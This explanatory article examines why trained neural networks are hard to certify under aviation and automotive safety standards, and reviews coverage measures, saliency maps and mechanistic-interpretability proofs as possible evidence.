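# The black-box problem in the safety certification of deep learning

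## What a safety sign-off requires and what a neural network is

Safety certification, or sign-off, is the decision by an authority or a responsible assessor that evidence shows a system to be safe enough for a stated use. Aircraft need it before they carry passengers, and makers of cars and trains face comparable assessments. For software, the decision has long rested on written requirements and on evidence that the program meets them and does nothing else. Deep learning produces a deep neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants are adjusted by a training algorithm using examples. Engineers can read every constant in the finished network and still be unable to explain its answers. This opacity is why people call neural networks black boxes. The black-box problem in certification is whether an authority can sign off such a system, and on what evidence.

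### Hazards and criticality levels

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes all certification as scrutiny of an argument. The maker claims that a system is safe, offers evidence, and has to show why the evidence justifies the claim. In some industries, the maker writes out the full argument in a document called a safety case. Aviation relies mostly on standards instead. A committee of manufacturers, authorities and other interested parties agrees on what evidence to require, and the applicant supplies it. The committee leaves most of its reasons unwritten. Rushby considers this a weakness because an applicant with a new technique cannot easily tell what an old requirement was for.

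An aircraft manufacturer begins a safety assessment by listing the aircraft's functions, working out what would happen if each one stopped or misbehaved, and grading the result by severity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *AC 25.1309-1B* gives the grades for large aircraft in the United States and the maximum frequency allowed for each kind of failure.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour | Software level |
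|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E |

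The last column gives the criticality level of the software that implements the function. In aviation, this level is called the design assurance level (DAL), and it determines how rigorous the development must be.

Rushby reconstructs the one-in-a-billion figure from a hypothetical fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of those hundred conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of only about one in a billion per hour. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

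Numbers like these suit parts that break at random, but software does not wear out. A mistake in it is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. The FAA notes that engineers traditionally found such mistakes by exhaustive testing and direct inspection, and still can for simple systems. Complex systems have too many states for this, so the FAA accepts what it calls development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where failure would do more harm.

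### From requirements to tested code

The standard DO-178C sets out this work for aircraft software. The US standards body RTCA issued it in late 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes it as ED-12C. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), an applicant should satisfy every objective that DO-178C attaches to the software's level. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has harmonised its own guidance, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, with the FAA's as far as practicable. Rushby counted 66 objectives at Level A, 65 at Level B, 57 at Level C and 28 at Level D in the previous edition, DO-178B.

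Much of the work is refining requirements step by step until they become code. Suppose an aircraft needs a warning against flying into the ground. The system requirement is to alert the crew in time to climb. A high-level software requirement makes this exact. With the landing gear up, the software must raise the warning if height above ground is below 500 feet or the aircraft is sinking faster than 3,000 feet per minute (both figures are invented). A low-level requirement then names the variables, their units and how often the computer must check them, in enough detail for a programmer to write the code directly. At each step a reviewer compares the new text with the text it refines, and for some objectives at the higher levels the reviewer must be independent of the developers.

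The developers also record which requirement led to which piece of design and code, a practice called traceability. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) states that every line of code must be traced to a requirement and every requirement to code. If a requirement has no corresponding code, a function is missing. Code that no requirement calls for may be an unintended function, so someone has to explain it or remove it.

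Engineers also derive the tests from the requirements. They run the tests and then measure how much of the code was exercised, which is called structural coverage. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains this with the decision "A or B". In the ground warning, A is "too low" and B is "sinking too fast", and three tests are enough.

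| Test | A: too low | B: sinking too fast | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | yes |
| 3 | false | false | no |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A independently affects the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for B. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", test 1 would produce no warning, which would reveal the mistake. A weaker pair of tests, with both conditions true and then both false, would pass with either word.

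MC/DC is a compromise between thoroughness and the number of tests. A decision with *n* inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, but MC/DC generally needs a minimum of *n* + 1 tests. In an exercise by Hayhurst and colleagues, testing every combination of 36 inputs at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years. MC/DC could require as few as 37 tests. Lower levels have weaker requirements. Level B requires each decision to come out both true and false, and Level C requires each statement to run at least once.

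Coverage matters to certification mainly because it helps rule out unintended functions. Tests derived from requirements can show that the intended functions work, but they may never run code that doesn't implement any requirement. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that if the tests pass and also run all of the code, there is better reason to believe it has no unintended functions. Rushby points out that MC/DC also forces engineers to write very detailed requirements, because tests derived from the requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements have nearly the same branches.

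DO-178C allows formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a program's properties, to replace certain forms of testing, as Moy, Ledinot and colleagues describe in *Testing or Formal Verification*. The analysis has to be sound, which means it may raise false alarms but must never pass a program that breaks the property being checked.

All of this is verification, which means showing that a system satisfies its written requirements. Validation is the separate task of showing that the requirements, and the system built to them, serve what people intended. The FAA asks applicants to validate that requirements are complete and correct and to verify that the design meets them. Rushby gives the example of a fuel management system. Its software can pump fuel between the tanks exactly as the requirements state, but that does little good if the requirements let the aircraft go out of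 balance or starve an engine.

Conventional software seems to go wrong at validation. From incident reports and anecdotal evidence, Rushby concluded that essentially all flight software failures came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. The evidence is thin because companies do not publish their internal data. Rushby also knew of no crash in passenger service attributed to software error, but wrote before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In both, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, which its design allowed.

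There is a puzzle in this system. The safety targets are failure rates, but DO-178C asks for evidence of correctness, and simply asks for more of it at higher levels. Rushby's way of connecting the two, which builds on earlier work by other researchers, is to ask how likely the software is to be perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Then

P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(software fails, given that it is imperfect).

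Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and require tests to show that it fails less than once in about 1,000 demands. Aviation authorities in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so they rely on the work under DO-178C to make the chance of any flaw tiny. Rushby doubted that this chance gets as low as one in a billion. Based on known incidents, he thought recent aircraft software might fail at a rate of around one in ten million per hour, or worse. Allowing for the heavy system testing that aircraft also undergo, he put the chance of imperfection at Level A nearer one in 10,000. Even for conventional software, then, authorities infer the one-in-a-billion figure from the care taken in development, and nobody measures it. It would be unfair to hold neural networks to a measurement that conventional software has never passed.

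### Cars and operating conditions

The corresponding standard for cars is ISO 26262. Engineers start with a hazard analysis and rate each hazard on three factors, which the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International lists as severity (how bad the injury would be), exposure (how often people are present in the dangerous situation) and controllability (whether someone could still avoid the harm). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from ASIL A for the lowest risk to ASIL D for the highest, which ISO uses to specify which of the standard's requirements apply. Development follows the "V model", in which engineers refine requirements down one side of the V until they become code, then test up the other side, checking each level of testing against the matching level of requirements. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 software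 techniques in the standard, each recommended more or less strongly depending on the ASIL. NASA lists ISO 26262 at ASIL D among the standards that call for MC/DC.

The part of ISO 26262 on hazard analysis, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2018), does not address the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. This omission matters a great deal for cameras, because a pedestrian detector can miss a pedestrian even when its chips have no faults and its code has no bugs.

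Any safety claim also depends on where and when the system will operate. Engineers write these conditions down for automated functions as an operational design domain, or ODD. A runway detector's ODD might specify daylight, a minimum visibility, paved runways with standard markings and a range of approach angles. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that when Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network to advise pilots on cruise altitude, its submission to the FAA included the ODD, training data and test results. The ODD limits what the evidence has to cover, but for a camera it still leaves an enormous number of possible images.

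### How a convolutional network computes

Most of the difficult cases in certification involve networks that process images, which are usually convolutional networks. A convolutional network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, over the image. As an example, the grid below gives the brightness of fifteen pixels that show a bright stripe on a dark background.

```
2  2  8  8  2
2  2  8  8  2
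2  2  8  8  2
```

Here is a filter of nine numbers.

```
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
```

A convolution slides the filter across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each brightness by the filter number on top of it and adds the products. When the filter is over the three left-hand columns, each row gives (−1 × 2) + (0 × 2) + (1 × 8) = 6, so the three rows give 18. One column to the right, the sum is 18 again. One column further, each row gives (−1 × 8) + (0 × 8) + (1 × 2) = −6, for a total of −18.

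The network then adds a constant, called a bias, to each result. With a bias of −6, the three results become 12, 12 and −24. Next, the network applies the function ReLU, written max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, leaving 12, 12 and 0. These values are positive where the picture changes from dark to bright, reading from left to right, and zero where it changes from bright to dark.

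A real layer has many filters, and each one produces its own grid of results. The next layer slides its filters over those grids. This repeats through many layers, so later numbers depend on increasingly large patches of the image. At the end, the network combines the remaining values into a score. In the small example, suppose the last layer multiplies the three values by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 and adds −0.8. The score is 0.6 + 1.2 + 0 − 0.8 = 1.0. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a score *s*, converts this to a number between 0 and 1, here 0.73. An engineer might set the system to report a stripe whenever the number exceeds 0.5.

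The multipliers and biases are the network's weights. This example has 14 of them, and networks that read camera images commonly have millions. Training sets the weights, starting from random values and using a large collection of images that people have labelled with the right answer. For each image, or small batch of images, the algorithm computes a penalty for the difference between the output and the label, then uses calculus to work out how the penalty would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the penalty.

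If the picture's label is "stripe", the right output is 1. With the usual penalty for yes-or-no answers, the slope of the penalty for a weight in the last layer is the error in the output times the value that the weight multiplies. The error is 0.73 − 1 = −0.27, so the slope for the first weight is about −0.27 × 12, or −3.2. With a step size of 0.001, the first weight rises from 0.05 to 0.0532 and the second from 0.10 to 0.1032. The third stays at 0.40 because the value it multiplies was zero, and the bias hardly changes. The output for the same picture is now 0.75 instead of 0.73. Training repeats this step many times over all the examples and also adjusts the numbers inside the filters.

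Engineers choose the architecture of such a system, meaning the number and size of the layers and how they connect. They also collect and label the data and pick the penalty that serves as the training objective. But nobody writes the decision rule, which determines which patterns of pixels count as a stripe, a runway or a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues observe that training implements the required function, and that the architecture is closer to a generic layer for executing it. The 500 in the ground warning's code came from a requirement, whereas the 0.0532 in the network resulted from a long series of small corrections during training.

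Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, analyse only networks that engineers train during development and then freeze, as does most certification work. A frozen network applies the same arithmetic to every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, stress that its outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable". But Salay and colleagues note that training a network again on the same data may produce quite different weights, even if the two networks behave much alike, and this makes it hard to reuse an old safety assessment after retraining.

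### The argument against signing off a network

Aviation's standards bodies have documented the gap between these two ways of building software. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle and aerospace engineers, formed a joint committee with EUROCAE in 2019. The committee's Statement of Concerns, published on 30 April 2021 as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), assesses whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning. A later presentation by the committee, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarizes the concerns. Machine learning starts from data rather than from knowledge written down as requirements and models. People design conventional software for others to read and audit, but they cannot directly understand the design inside a trained model. Unlike conventional source code, the low-level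 design produced by training does not trace to functional requirements.

The committee did not conclude that certification is impossible. As Bezzecchi and colleagues report, it found that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. The stronger claim, that authorities cannot sign off a neural network in a highly critical role, needs a longer argument:

1. At high criticality, sign-off needs evidence that the system meets its requirements and does nothing unintended.
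2. Such evidence comes from reading the design, from proof, or from enough testing.
3. Nobody can read a trained network as a design.
4. Nobody can state a network's requirements exactly and prove that it meets them.
5. Testing cannot reach the failure rates required.

Therefore an authority cannot sign off a trained network for such a role.

Cheng, Diehl and colleagues argued in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) that certification depends on a valid specification, an understandable implementation and a correct implementation, and that neural networks pose problems for all three. A specification, in the strict sense, states the required behaviour precisely enough to judge any output right or wrong.

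The conclusion follows if all five premises are true, but each is open to challenge. The first premise is limited to high criticality. This limit matters because Dmitriev and colleagues found that a frozen network could meet all the DO-178C objectives for Level D, where a failure would have only minor effects. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, and DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D. Their result depends on the lack of such objectives, so it does not carry over to Levels A to C.

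The list of sources of evidence in premise 2 comes from practice with conventional software and may be incomplete. DO-178B already let an applicant propose another method if it served the intent of an objective. But the reasons behind the standard are unwritten, so someone first has to establish what that intent was.

Premise 3 is the black-box claim itself. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) states in the terms of DO-178C that there is no low-level design to trace, because the training process and the weights have replaced source code and the requirements document specifies neither. Whether people could learn to read the weights in some other way is a separate question.

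Premise 4 combines two difficulties, and one can occur without the other. A requirement to "identify pedestrians" is easy to write, but Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone can turn it into a complete specification, because people recognise pedestrians partly from examples and not by rule. They add that partial specifications are still possible, such as a rule that a detector must not report a pedestrian nine feet tall. When engineers can state a property exactly, they can sometimes prove it. Cheng and colleagues studied a small network that suggests manoeuvres for a car on a highway. They proved, in about three hours of computing, that it would never suggest moving left at more than three metres per second when another vehicle was on the left. The network's input was 84 numbers describing the traffic, not a camera image.

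Premise 5 rests mostly on arithmetic. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody will observe a rate of one failure per billion hours by running a single system and waiting. The same holds for conventional software, which is why aviation came to rely on development assurance. If premises 3 and 4 are right, neural networks, unlike conventional software, have no alternative to testing.

Someone who accepts all five premises still has two options. The first is to require less of the network, by giving it a less critical job or surrounding it with conventional components that keep its mistakes from doing harm. The second is to change the evidence that authorities accept, which the SAE and EUROCAE committee set out to do when it began drafting a standard for learned systems. Collins Aerospace did both with its cruise-altitude adviser. It chose a Level D function in which the pilot always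 makes the decision, and it agreed with the FAA on how new kinds of evidence about the network could satisfy the existing rules.

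## What "black box" means when every weight can be read

Premise 3 holds that nobody can read a trained network as a design. People usually express this by calling the network a black box, but they use that phrase for several different problems. Some of these have remedies or do not arise with the networks that come up for certification.

### Secrecy, randomness, unpredictability and opacity

In software testing, a black box is a program whose inner workings the tester cannot see. A pedestrian detector may be a black box to the carmaker that buys it if the supplier keeps the weights secret. That is a commercial problem, and an authority can solve it by requiring access to the weights as a condition of approval. The debate about certification generally assumes that developer and assessor both have every weight.

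A network with frozen weights does not behave at random, apart from small exceptions, though some people use "black box" to mean that it does. Three of the 49 practitioners whom Borg, Englund and colleagues surveyed for *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) named non-determinism as the main challenge of machine learning. The exceptions are that parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits, and that a few designs deliberately draw random numbers in operation. Engineers can control both. Randomness in training is harder to control. Valentin (2022) notes in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* that, because of it, proofs that training will find the best possible network generally do not apply. An assessor therefore has to examine the particular network that training produced.

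A network can also be hard to predict, because nobody can tell what it will answer for a new image without running it. This is different from being hard to understand. Physicists know the exact equations of a double pendulum but still can't say where it will be in a minute. With networks, the worry is that changes which seem irrelevant to a person can alter the answer. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) call this brittleness in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. Their examples include a monkey that the detector labels a "person" once someone pastes a guitar over the picture, and objects that drop in and out of detection between nearly identical video frames. Engineers can measure brittleness, and can sometimes prove limits on it, without understanding the network.

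Opacity remains even when the weights are open and the arithmetic is repeatable, and premise 3 depends on opacity alone.

### Where opacity comes from

Valentin's main example is a camera that estimates how far an aircraft is to one side of the runway centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. A conventional program might find the painted edge lines, fit straight lines to them, work out where those lines would meet, and calculate the two answers by geometry. Each intermediate result has a name, a unit and a correct value. If the calculated distance is wrong, an engineer can check the intermediate results to see whether the line fitting or the geometry failed.

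A network doing the same job also computes intermediate results, often millions of them, but none has a name. Valentin points out that without such symbolic variables, it is hard or impossible to check whether the network has captured a known mechanism. For instance, an engineer knows that the time of day doesn't affect where the aircraft is. In the conventional program, a reviewer can confirm that the geometry calculations use nothing related to brightness, but the network has no part labeled as geometry to inspect.

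Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch list this incomprehensibility among fourteen safety concerns about deep learning in automated driving, and give two causes. First, training replaces feature extractors that people designed and understood with learned ones, which are mostly counterintuitive when the input is raw pixels. Second, the large number of neurons (the units that each compute one value) and the non-linear functions between them hide how the features lead to the output. A single neuron may also represent more than one thing. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes neurons in language models that respond to several unrelated inputs.

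The non-linear functions also make the classic way of checking a program, following each path through it, impractical. Each ReLU either passes its value or outputs zero. Three ReLUs give at most 2³ = 8 combinations, which a reviewer could study one by one, but 300 give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, and a camera network may have far more ReLUs than that.

This breaks traceability. In a contribution to the seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, Markus Borg asked what happens when the trace link from a safety requirement ends in a neural network. The link could lead to the code that calls the machine-learning library, to the architecture, to the weights or to particular training images, and Borg thought that assessors might want several of these. An engineer can record such links, but the purpose of tracing is to find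 missing or unintended functions, and a link from "detect pedestrians" to a file of 50 million weights does not help anyone do that.

### Review and code coverage

Structural coverage does not help much either, because it measures only the code, and a network's behaviour is in its weights, which the code reads as data. The program that runs a network is short. It multiplies, adds, applies ReLU and moves on to the next position or layer. In the small stripe detector described earlier, one picture of a stripe runs every line, which achieves full statement coverage. The same picture also produces both outcomes of the ReLU comparison, because two of the three sums are positive and one is negative. Adding a picture without a stripe produces both outcomes of the final yes-or-no decision, which is enough for MC/DC, the criterion for the most critical aircraft software. A network with millions of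 weights may also need only two tests, fewer than the three that the ground warning needed for a single "or".

Salay and colleagues in Canada went through the car standard ISO 26262 to see how much else would fail in this way. Of the 75 techniques they counted, 34 are meant for individual software units. About 40% of those 34 do not apply to a neural network, and the rest either work as they stand or need adapting. Testing at boundary values still works because it already treats the unit as a black box. So does fault injection, in which engineers damage some weights and watch the effect. A walk-through, in which reviewers read the implementation together step by step, would need adapting.

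The 40% figure overstates the effect of opacity. Many of the techniques that do not apply to networks are rules of coding style, such as the one against using a variable name for more than one purpose, and a network has no variable names. Salay and colleagues observed that the standard's bias towards languages like C also excludes other mature styles of programming. They recommended that the standard state the purpose of each technique, so that developers could achieve it in other ways.

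A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), separates the causes better. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods and assessed which would still apply if a component lacked a specification, and which would still apply if people could not interpret the component. They scored each case by giving a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one and averaging over the four ASILs. A score of 1 would mean that every method still applies.

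| Condition | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the component | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Opacity rules out about three quarters of verification methods but hardly any testing methods, while the lack of a specification rules out about half of each. The two authors did not score systems with both problems, such as a pedestrian detector. The figures rest on their own judgement of each method, and they count methods without measuring how much each contributes to safety. Still, the pattern makes sense, because inspection and walk-through require someone who can follow how the system works, while a test requires only an input and a correct answer.

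Salay and Czarnecki also noticed that a network can pass a test for the wrong reason, which the scores do not show. For example, it may recognise the pavement where pedestrians usually stand rather than the pedestrians themselves. They regarded this as a form of unintended function and proposed that developers analyse why each test passed or failed, which requires some ability to interpret the network.

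Engineers in industry were running into the same difficulties. Borg and colleagues held six workshops with automotive experts in Sweden, in a project whose partners included Volvo's car and truck makers. The workshops mostly raised questions. Participants asked whether ISO 26262 would class a network as a software unit or a component, what would count as sufficient test coverage of a network when the standard asks for complete coverage, and whether a misclassification could count as a hardware failure. The last question is shrewd because the standard accepts a very low rate of random hardware failures but treats every failed software test as serious, and a trained network nearly always fails some tests.

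In the accompanying survey, conducted in summer 2017, 29 of the 49 respondents agreed that their organisations found verification and validation of machine learning particularly difficult, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. Respondents who knew more about machine learning tended to rate the lack of transparency as a more important challenge. The researchers recruited through their own network and LinkedIn, so the results are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. The workshops and both Canadian assessments concern the 2011 first edition of ISO 26262 and are now mainly of historical interest. The underlying difficulty has persisted, however. Abrecht and colleagues wrote in 2024 that because these systems are incomprehensible, they can mostly be tested only statistically, as black boxes.

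### Neuron coverage

Kexin Pei and colleagues had already proposed one answer to the workshops' question about coverage. Their 2017 measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. They found that ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the code of each network they studied but activated at most about a third of its neurons, so neuron coverage at least distinguished small test sets from large ones. Other researchers adapted MC/DC by looking for pairs of tests in which a change in one neuron switches a neuron in the next layer. Salay and Czarnecki suggested that such measures could serve the same purpose as the old ones.

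The stripe detector, whose three neurons have the multipliers 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, shows why this is doubtful. An output above 0.5 counts as detecting a bright stripe. Each test picture below has three identical rows, so one row is enough to describe it.

| Row of pixels | Picture | Neurons | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 2 8 8 2 | bright stripe | 12, 12, 0 | 0.73 | right |
| 2 2 2 8 8 | bright stripe at the edge | 0, 12, 12 | 0.99 | right |
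| 2 2 2 2 2 | no stripe | 0, 0, 0 | 0.31 | right |
| 8 8 2 2 8 | dark stripe | 0, 0, 12 | 0.98 | wrong |

The first three tests pass, and together they switch every neuron both on and off, so neuron coverage is complete. Yet the detector mistakes a dark stripe for a bright one, with higher confidence than it has for the bright stripe in the first row.

Code coverage helps expose unintended functions because each branch should correspond to something in the requirements. Neurons don't correspond to requirements in this way, so an engineer can't tell from an inactive neuron what to test next, and an active one may be serving an unintended purpose.

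In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues compared test sets they had generated with higher and lower neuron coverage. Raising coverage produced tests that found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the networks towards a narrower range of answers. Neuron coverage can still reveal that a test set is very thin, but a high figure is not evidence that a network does nothing unintended.

### Heat maps

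The field of interpretability builds tools meant to translate a network's weights, which nobody can understand directly, into something people can. Its best-known tool for images is the saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture to show which pixels mattered most. A simple version uses the same calculus as training. For each pixel, it computes how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixel by the size of the effect.

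For the dark stripe in the table, only the third neuron is active. The score falls by 0.40 for each unit of brightness added to a pixel in the third column and rises by 0.40 for each unit added in the fifth, so the heat map highlights only those two columns. For the bright stripe at the edge, which the detector gets right, the map is again strongest in those two columns, with weaker values of 0.10 in the second and fourth. A reviewer comparing the two maps would see the network responding to the edge of a stripe both times and might well approve of both. The maps show where the network is sensitive, but the mistake is in how it uses the information there.

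Some popular maps depend little on what the network has learned, so they can look convincing regardless. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. Maps made from plain slopes changed, as they should. Maps from two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed much the same even after the later layers were random, and mostly traced the edges in the picture. In other experiments, researchers moved the hot region by making tiny changes to an image that left the network's answer unchanged.

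Tools that explain a network's answers in words have a related weakness. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish introspective explanations, which describe the network's actual computation, from justifications, which come from a second model trained to imitate how people would defend the answer. Justifications are easier to follow, but they cannot support a safety argument because they would sound just as sensible if the network had based its answer on the pavement.

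Heat maps are still useful in development. If a map highlights the pavement every time, engineers can test whether the network relies on it by showing the network pedestrians on grass. But a map that highlights the pedestrian is only weak evidence that the network has no such faults, which is what certification needs to establish.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A more ambitious approach, called mechanistic interpretability, tries to recover the algorithm that training has produced. It is a little like reverse engineering a program without its source code. Researchers look for groups of weights that do an identifiable job, guess what the job is, and test the guess by switching off parts of the network. A correct and complete account would be close to the missing design, but it is hard to know whether an account is correct and complete. One group of researchers proposed to find out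 by using the account in a mathematical proof.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were single-layer transformers, small versions of the type behind language models, and on average they got 99.92% of all possible lists right. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention sets how much each item in the list influences the answer. The researchers found that increasing a number by one multiplied its influence by about 3.4, that the order of the list hardly mattered, and that the network then copied the number with the most influence as its answer.

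Running such a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists proves how accurate it is. This requires no understanding of the network, but the number of runs multiplies by 64 with every number added to the list. The explanation makes shorter proofs possible. Gross and colleagues showed that the network is sure to get a list right if it gets a set of simpler lists right, each with at most three different numbers from the original. The number of simpler lists grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for instance by replacing a large table of attention values with a simple rule that depends only on the size of the number.

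A proof that leaves out part of the network has to assume that part does as much damage as possible. A proof based on a poor explanation leaves out a lot, so its guarantee is weak. The researchers tried 102 ways of constructing a proof, including these three.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.31% |
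| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Among the shortest proofs, those based on a more faithful simplification gave better guarantees at the same length. The method therefore penalises an explanation for being wrong, which heat maps cannot do. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade the accuracy and simplicity of explanations from other methods.

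The result is much weaker as evidence for certification. A guarantee of 95.31% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the possible lists, while the networks give about 13,000. Some of the proofs that needed little compute guaranteed an accuracy of almost zero. Gross and colleagues traced the problem to small leftover errors that nobody can explain. Each is harmless in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where they all combine in the worst way, and even in a one-layer network that worst-case error could be orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, proofs for deeper networks will be harder still. The task also had an exact specification, which pedestrian detection lacks.

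Later work has tried to avoid writing each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a second network trained to express the first network's internal values, across many layers, as combinations of a few features. The remaining error comes mainly from interactions between features. When the researchers penalized these interactions while training crosscoders on a small story-writing model, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of the layer's contribution, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The guarantees are informative within a single layer of one type, but for the whole model they are still too loose to tell us anything, and the paper calls the procedure not yet practical for large models.

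In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits in image networks. A circuit is a small part of a network that can stand in for the whole. Earlier methods compared the circuit with the network on sample images. Hadad and colleagues join the two into one larger network with a shared input, then use a verification program that calculates bounds on the outputs instead of sampling them. With it, they prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance for any image within a small distance of the chosen ones. They then delete parts of the circuit for as long as the proof still holds. Circuits found by sampling failed this standard even under minute changes to the image. The proof covers only images close to the chosen ones, and the networks are standard test cases for verification tools. The proof also doesn't establish whether a person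 can understand the circuit or whether what it does is right.

Many interpretability tools for language models report the features of a simpler replacement network. Ladner and Althoff give a reason to be cautious about any such substitute, because its features can change even when the meaning of the input doesn't. In one example, the strongest features for a sentence concern growing a pathogen, but after a word is swapped for a synonym, they concern workplace culture. Across five families of models, replacing a single word typically left roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 strongest features in place, and rephrasing the whole sentence left roughly 5 to 14. For one layer of GPT-2, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 would remain under every allowed change, even after retraining the replacement to be more faithful. Some of the instability comes from the model itself, which changed its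 prediction for 21% of the smallest rewordings. Their tools also had to analyze each layer separately because a full model is still too large. Camera networks may behave differently, but anyone who wants to certify one based on its features would have to show that those features remain stable when the light changes.

So far, mechanistic interpretability can provide a proof for a toy network or a local guarantee for a small one. No one has used it to turn a full camera network into something a reviewer could check against requirements. This supports premise 3 as a description of current practice, but it doesn't show that the limit is permanent. It also doesn't support premise 4, because verification programs can prove some properties of a network whose weights nobody understands.

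### Pilots and drivers are opaque too

One objection is that if opacity ruled out approval, no human could be licensed to fly or drive. Authorities license pilots and drivers without examining their brains. Neuroscientists cannot trace "keep clear of other traffic" to particular neurons, and people's accounts of their own decisions are often unreliable.

The comparison shows that opacity alone is no bar to being trusted with lives, but it leaves out how much examiners assume about a human candidate. An airline pilot in the United States normally needs 1,500 hours of flight time, which is far too little to demonstrate a failure rate of even one in 10,000 hours. Examiners can accept so little evidence because they know from long experience what people find easy and hard. They can assume that someone who can land in daylight and explain what a crosswind does will probably cope with a runway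 of an unfamiliar colour. Nobody has that kind of experience with networks, so a certifier can't assume that a network will avoid mistakes a human candidate wouldn't make, such as mistaking a monkey with a guitar for a person.

Two pilots in a cockpit have different weaknesses and can correct each other, whereas a thousand aircraft running the same network share the same flaw and may all meet the weather that triggers it on the same day. But a network also has advantages over a human pilot. Engineers can test it on millions of images, replay the exact moment of a failure, and correct every copy at once, and it does not get tired or drunk. The objection based on human licensing therefore succeeds against the claim that an authority must understand whatever it approves, but it also means that testing must establish everything an examiner can assume about a human being.

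### Using interpretable models instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a widely cited 2019 article that people should stop trying to explain black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models that are interpretable from the start. An explanation that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary, and one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or number of previous convictions, a short list of rules often does about as well as a complicated model.

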